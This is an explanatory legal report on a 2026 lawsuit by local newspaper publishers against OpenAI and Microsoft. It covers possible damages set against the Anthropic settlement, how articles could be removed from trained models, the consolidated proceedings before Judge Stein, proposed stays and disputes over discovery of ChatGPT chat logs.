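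Anthropic's settlement was over pirated books. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) points out that the earlier fair use ruling in the case still permits training on legally acquired books. The Richner publishers do not allege that OpenAI got their articles from pirate sites. Their closest allegation is about paywalls, and they have no example to support it.

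Anthropic also risked statutory damages for all the books, which would have totaled at least $362 million and could in theory have reached $72 billion. The five registered publishers could seek comparable damages from OpenAI only if they own a very large number of registered works and a court counts each article separately.

A book qualified for payment only if its owner had registered the copyright within five years of publication, and also either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. These conditions allowed the authors to seek statutory damages for every book in the group. Some owners who had not registered objected to being left out. The judge overruled their objections, noting that they kept their right to sue.

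Under the terms of the Anthropic settlement, the thirty publishers would get nothing for infringement. The five might get little, because that settlement counted works by registration number. A newspaper can register a whole month of issues under one number, so 1,000 articles from 40 consecutive daily issues might have only two registrations. At $3,000 per registration, the publisher would get $6,000 for all 1,000 articles. The newspapers' lawyers would surely argue for a different way of counting.

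The settlement also suggests a limit on the largest CMI awards. Some authors thought $3,000 was too little when the law allowed up to $150,000. The judge replied by quoting a warning from an earlier privacy case that a court may find a multi-billion-dollar verdict so disproportionate that it violates the constitutional right to due process. The minimum CMI award of $2,500 is about 80 times the $30 that an article might earn in licence fees, and OpenAI would probably use that comparison to attack a $2.5 billion verdict.

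### Removing an article from a model

The publishers also want OpenAI and Microsoft to remove every copy of the registered works from training sets and models. They rely on section 503(b) of the Copyright Act, which lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies as part of a final judgment.

Removing an article from a training set is mostly a matter of finding it. OpenAI would search for the text, delete it and check for copies from other websites or in backups. Near-duplicates would make this tedious, but engineers already remove unwanted text from datasets in similar ways.

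A trained model has no file to delete. Every text in the training data adjusted the same parameters, so nobody can pick out the part of each number that came from the story about the town library. OpenAI would have three main options:

1. It could delete the article from the data and train a new model from the beginning. This is the only sure method, but Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train.
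2. It could try "unlearning", which means training the existing model further so that it becomes less likely to produce the article's wording. This is much cheaper, but it can damage what the model learned from other texts, and the wording sometimes returns after later changes to the model.
3. It could add a filter that blocks answers matching the article. Users would no longer see the text, but the model would be unchanged.

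Before a court ordered any of these, the publishers would need to show which registered works a particular model has memorized.

A court might well order payment instead. Under a 2006 Supreme Court decision about patents, a plaintiff who wants a permanent injunction must show that it faces irreparable harm, that money would not be enough, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest. The Second Circuit applies the same test to copyright. The five publishers say money cannot repair their injury, but that is hard to reconcile with the coalition's complaint that nobody offered small papers a licence. Four justices in the patent case also warned against injunctions that give the owner of a small component undue leverage over a whole product. Making OpenAI spend $100 million on a new model because of 1,000 articles would be an extreme example.

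The New York Times and other publishers were the defendants in a similar dispute in 2001, when the Supreme Court ruled that they had infringed freelance writers' copyrights by putting the writers' articles in electronic databases without permission. The publishers warned that removing the articles would leave gaps in the historical record. The Court replied that infringement did not have to lead to an injunction, and that the parties or the courts could find a way to pay the writers and keep the articles available. Judge Stein could take the same approach by awarding damages for past copying and leaving the companies to negotiate a licence, or by setting a continuing fee himself.

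The authors who sued Anthropic did not get any models deleted either. Under the settlement, Anthropic must destroy the pirated files and copies made from them, but the company said those files were not in the training data of any model it had released commercially. The judge overruled an objector who wanted models deleted, because deletion went beyond the settlement. A court could still order deletion after a trial.

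The thirty publishers without infringement claims might be able to use section 1203, which lets a court order the modification or destruction of a product "involved in the violation" of the CMI rules. The publishers do not mention this power, although their general request for any other appropriate relief might cover it. OpenAI could argue that the product involved was the software that extracted the text, not the model it trained afterwards. A court could also order a smaller change, such as restoring the missing titles and bylines to the stored articles.

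## Where the case stands in court

On 29 June 2026, five days after the Richner publishers sued, a federal judge in New York, almost certainly Sidney Stein, asked them why he should not stay (pause) their case. The stay would last until he had ruled on the requests for summary judgment, a decision without trial, in the older, consolidated OpenAI cases. The legal news service Mealey's reported the order the next day in *Judge* (2026).

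Neither the publishers' response to the stay request nor an order granting or refusing it has been found. Two other publishers that faced the same question agreed to wait, so this suit is probably on hold too, but only the court's docket could confirm that.

### What consolidation does

When similar lawsuits are pending in different federal districts, a panel of judges can send them all to one judge for pretrial proceedings. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2025) did this with twelve suits against OpenAI, eight of them already in New York and four in northern California. OpenAI had wanted them all in California, and most of the plaintiffs had opposed consolidation anywhere. The panel thought a single judge could prevent conflicting rulings and spare both sides from gathering the same evidence about OpenAI's training methods several times.

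The cases remain separate lawsuits. *Case Management Order No. 1* (Stein, 2025) kept a separate docket for each case alongside the shared one. Each plaintiff also keeps its own claims and has to support them with its own facts, so a single opinion in April 2025 could dismiss the Times's claim over copyright management information but let Alden's dailies pursue theirs.

The trials can be separate too. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that a judge who receives a case from another district for pretrial work cannot keep it for trial, so any transferred case that is still unresolved must normally return to its original district. The Richner publishers sued in Manhattan, so their trial would take place there.

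### The newspaper suits

| Plaintiffs | Filed | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 27 December 2023 | Awaiting summary judgment |
| Daily News and seven other Alden papers | 30 April 2024 | Awaiting summary judgment |
| California Newspapers Partnership and others | November 2025 | Stayed by agreement |
| Richner Communications and 34 others | 24 June 2026 | Stay proposed, outcome unknown |
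| The Seattle Times and Newsday, together | 4 September 2026 | No ruling reported |
| 26 more publishers represented by Platkin LLP | September 2026 | No ruling reported |
| USA Today | Autumn 2026 | No ruling reported |
| Emmerich Newspapers and others | 2 October 2026 | Conditionally transferred from Mississippi to Judge Stein |
| Boone Newsmedia | Autumn 2026 | Still in Mississippi |

Five news cases are active, brought by The Times, Alden's papers, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept and Ziff Davis.

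The claims in the later suits differ slightly. *Newsday sues OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright infringement* (D'Auria, 2026) reports that The Seattle Times and Newsday also allege trademark infringement. USA Today brings the same three claims that remain in the New York Times case, according to the blog *ChatGPT Is Eating the World*.

Emmerich's suit is the one most like the Richner publishers'. Emmerich owns small papers in Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas, and says nobody else covers local news in most of its markets. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI, Microsoft Sued by Mississippi Papers Over ChatGPT* (2026) quotes its complaint as saying the case arises from the companies' "systematic and willful theft" of articles, the same words that open the Richner complaint. Emmerich also accuses both companies of infringement but only OpenAI of removing copyright management information. The transfer to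 New York is conditional because the parties can still object to it. If it goes through and the claims survive, a Mississippi jury could eventually hear them.

These publishers must have known they would probably have to wait for the Times's case to go first. Suing now still helps them, because copyright claims can reach back only three years from the day a plaintiff files.

### The stays that other publishers accepted

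Judge Stein had already asked the same question in two other suits. His *Order* (Stein, 2025) gave the California Newspapers group eleven days in December to argue against a stay, and he made a similar order in a suit by U.S. News & World Report. Both plaintiffs agreed to stay their lawsuits, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *U.S. News & World Report, California Newspapers agree to stay lawsuits*.

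Encyclopaedia Britannica and the entertainment data company Gracenote each agreed with the defendants to stay their cases, and Judge Stein approved both stays on 21 April 2026. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein grants stay* reproduces Britannica's terms, which pause its case until he rules on summary judgment in the active cases. The parties then have 30 days to report to him and propose next steps. Either side can ask him to lift the stay sooner if it has a good reason. A stay of the Richner case would probably have similar terms, though he could set others.

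OpenAI tried to pause Ziff Davis's case in late 2025, complaining that the company had fallen behind in discovery. Ziff Davis evidently avoided a full stay, since OpenAI's September motion covers its case too. But Ziff Davis had sued early enough to take part in most of the discovery, while the Richner publishers joined the litigation after nearly all of it was over.

### What waiting costs and saves a small paper

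A stay would save the publishers a lot of work. By March 2026, the parties in the active cases had questioned witnesses in more than 180 depositions and produced over a million documents, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. They still expected to serve 35 to 40 expert reports. If the Richner case went ahead, OpenAI could ask all 35 publishers for emails, traffic records and licensing contracts, and could question someone from each. That might occupy one of The Rye Record's three employees for weeks. If Platkin LLP is paying the costs in return for a share of any winnings, the firm would keep much of the money saved.

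A stay would delay the publishers' case and prevent them from demanding evidence from OpenAI until it was lifted. The five registered publishers need to know which of their articles are in the training data, and the other thirty need to know what OpenAI's software did to their bylines.

The delay could be long. The Times sued in December 2023, and the deadline for gathering facts in its case was 26 months later, on 27 February 2026. If a stay ended in April 2027 and the Richner publishers needed only half as long, they would finish gathering facts in about May 2028. Some of the papers may have closed or changed hands by then.

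While waiting, publishers that have never registered their articles could start registering new issues. The publishers may also benefit from evidence that larger companies have paid to collect. PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief* (2026) reports an allegation that Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy of Bing's index and ran a secret crawler for it. If the underlying documents support the allegation, the five registered publishers could make a much stronger case against Microsoft than their complaint does. But many of those documents are under seal, and the publishers would need access to them.

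### How far a ruling in the Times's case would settle this one

If the Times loses, the Richner publishers are not bound by the result, because they are not parties to its case. If OpenAI loses, a 1979 Supreme Court decision allows a judge to stop it from contesting again, in the publishers' case, any issue it fought and lost against the Times. The judge can decline to do this, and normally there must be a final judgment first, so a Times victory on summary judgment would not have that effect immediately.

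The difference may not matter much in practice, because Judge Stein would presumably decide both cases. If he finds that training GPT-4 on Times articles was fair use, he is unlikely to rule differently on articles from the Santa Fe New Mexican. The five registered publishers could offer separate evidence of harm to local news markets, but they would be arguing against his recent opinion.

Even if the Times wins, each of the five Richner publishers would still have to show that it owned particular articles, registered them and sued in time, and that OpenAI copied them. The judge could also reject fair use without settling how much OpenAI owes. The Times and the other news plaintiffs argue that statutory damages should be counted per article, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). A ruling on that point could greatly affect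 how much the five publishers can recover.

For the thirty publishers that sue only over copyright management information (CMI), the most important question is whether OpenAI removed it intentionally. A finding about why OpenAI used its extraction software would carry over almost completely, at least for datasets it prepared in the same way. OpenAI's argument that websites gave implied permission for retrieval would carry over less well, because it depends on what each newspaper did to block crawlers.

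The older cases also cover fewer models. In December 2025, Stein paused Ziff Davis's claims over models not already in the litigation, including OpenAI's o1 models. The Richner complaint extends to GPT-5.5, a later model. The same reasoning might apply to GPT-5.5, but someone would first have to establish how OpenAI collected and prepared the model's training text.

He could also deny summary judgment to both sides and let a jury decide fair use. A stay on Britannica's terms would not automatically last through that trial, but OpenAI could ask him to extend it.

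### Fights over the evidence

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles most disputes over evidence in the consolidated litigation, and the losing side can file objections with Judge Stein. Several of her orders concern ChatGPT conversations, which are the best available record of the chatbot's responses to users.

In 2025 she ordered OpenAI to preserve its chat logs. OpenAI objected that this invaded users' privacy, and Sam Altman called for an "AI privilege" to protect conversations with chatbots, ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported.

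The parties next disputed how many logs the plaintiffs could see. The news plaintiffs wanted a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI (2025) proposed to search the sample itself, partly by looking for runs of words that matched the plaintiffs' articles, and to hand over only conversations that might be relevant. Judge Wang rejected this, and Judge Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* and a Bloomberg Law report quoted by Currier (2026). The choice matters because a search for matching words can easily miss a close paraphrase, and because plaintiffs need the irrelevant conversations if they want to check how common copying is.

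In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the 88 million older logs and parts of its president's journal, Bloomberg Law reported.

OpenAI has won some of these disputes. Judge Wang had ordered it to share its in-house lawyers' messages about training datasets that it had deleted, but Judge Stein set that order aside in February 2026. He held that the conclusions behind the order were "clearly erroneous or contrary to law", according to Law360 (2026).

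Few of these 108 million conversations are likely to repeat a local paper's articles, but searching logs OpenAI has already collected would be far easier than starting again. The papers would need the court's permission to use the logs.

The most serious dispute is over sanctions, the penalties a court can impose for misconduct. Judge Wang left an earlier request undecided in March. In July the news plaintiffs made another, accusing OpenAI of a "deliberate and systemic effort to obstruct discovery" (quoted in Copyhype, 2026). They allege that it misled the court about its ability to search its training data and deleted important evidence. *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) described the request as an escalation in a case that could shape the news industry's future. No ruling on the July request has been reported.

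Under the federal rules, a judge can impose the harshest penalties for lost electronic evidence only if the party that lost it meant to deprive its opponent of it. The judge can then tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party, or even enter judgment against it. If the loss was merely careless, the judge can only repair the damage to the other side.

Any penalty would probably apply only in the older cases, because the Richner publishers had not yet sued when most of the disputed events took place. A finding that OpenAI could search its training data all along would still help those publishers, because OpenAI could not easily claim in their case that such a search was impossible. A ruling for the Times would not restore deleted conversations, which may have included copies of local articles.

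### What happens next

On 23 October the two sides responded to each other's summary judgment motions of 4 September. Judge Stein accepted 56 friend-of-the-court briefs on 6 November (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). They include one from the News/Media Alliance, which may be the closest small papers come to being represented in the older cases.

A two-week extension probably moved the deadline for the last written arguments from 6 November to about 20 November. OpenAI has asked for a hearing, but no hearing date is public. In September, Axios expected Judge Stein to decide in the coming months whether all or part of the Times's case should go to trial in 2027.

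A separate timetable applies to retrieval (which the lawyers call grounding) and to ChatGPT's answers. The news plaintiffs had until 25 November to seek summary judgment against OpenAI on these issues. OpenAI's response is due on 11 December and any reply on 18 December. A ruling on all the issues is therefore very unlikely before 2027.

It is unclear whether the news plaintiffs met the first deadline. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, which had reported the timetable, showed no such filing on 26 November, but that was only a day after the deadline, and parties in these cases often file under seal and release a public version later. If the news plaintiffs did not file in time, they lost the chance to win those claims against OpenAI without a trial, but they could still take the claims to a jury.
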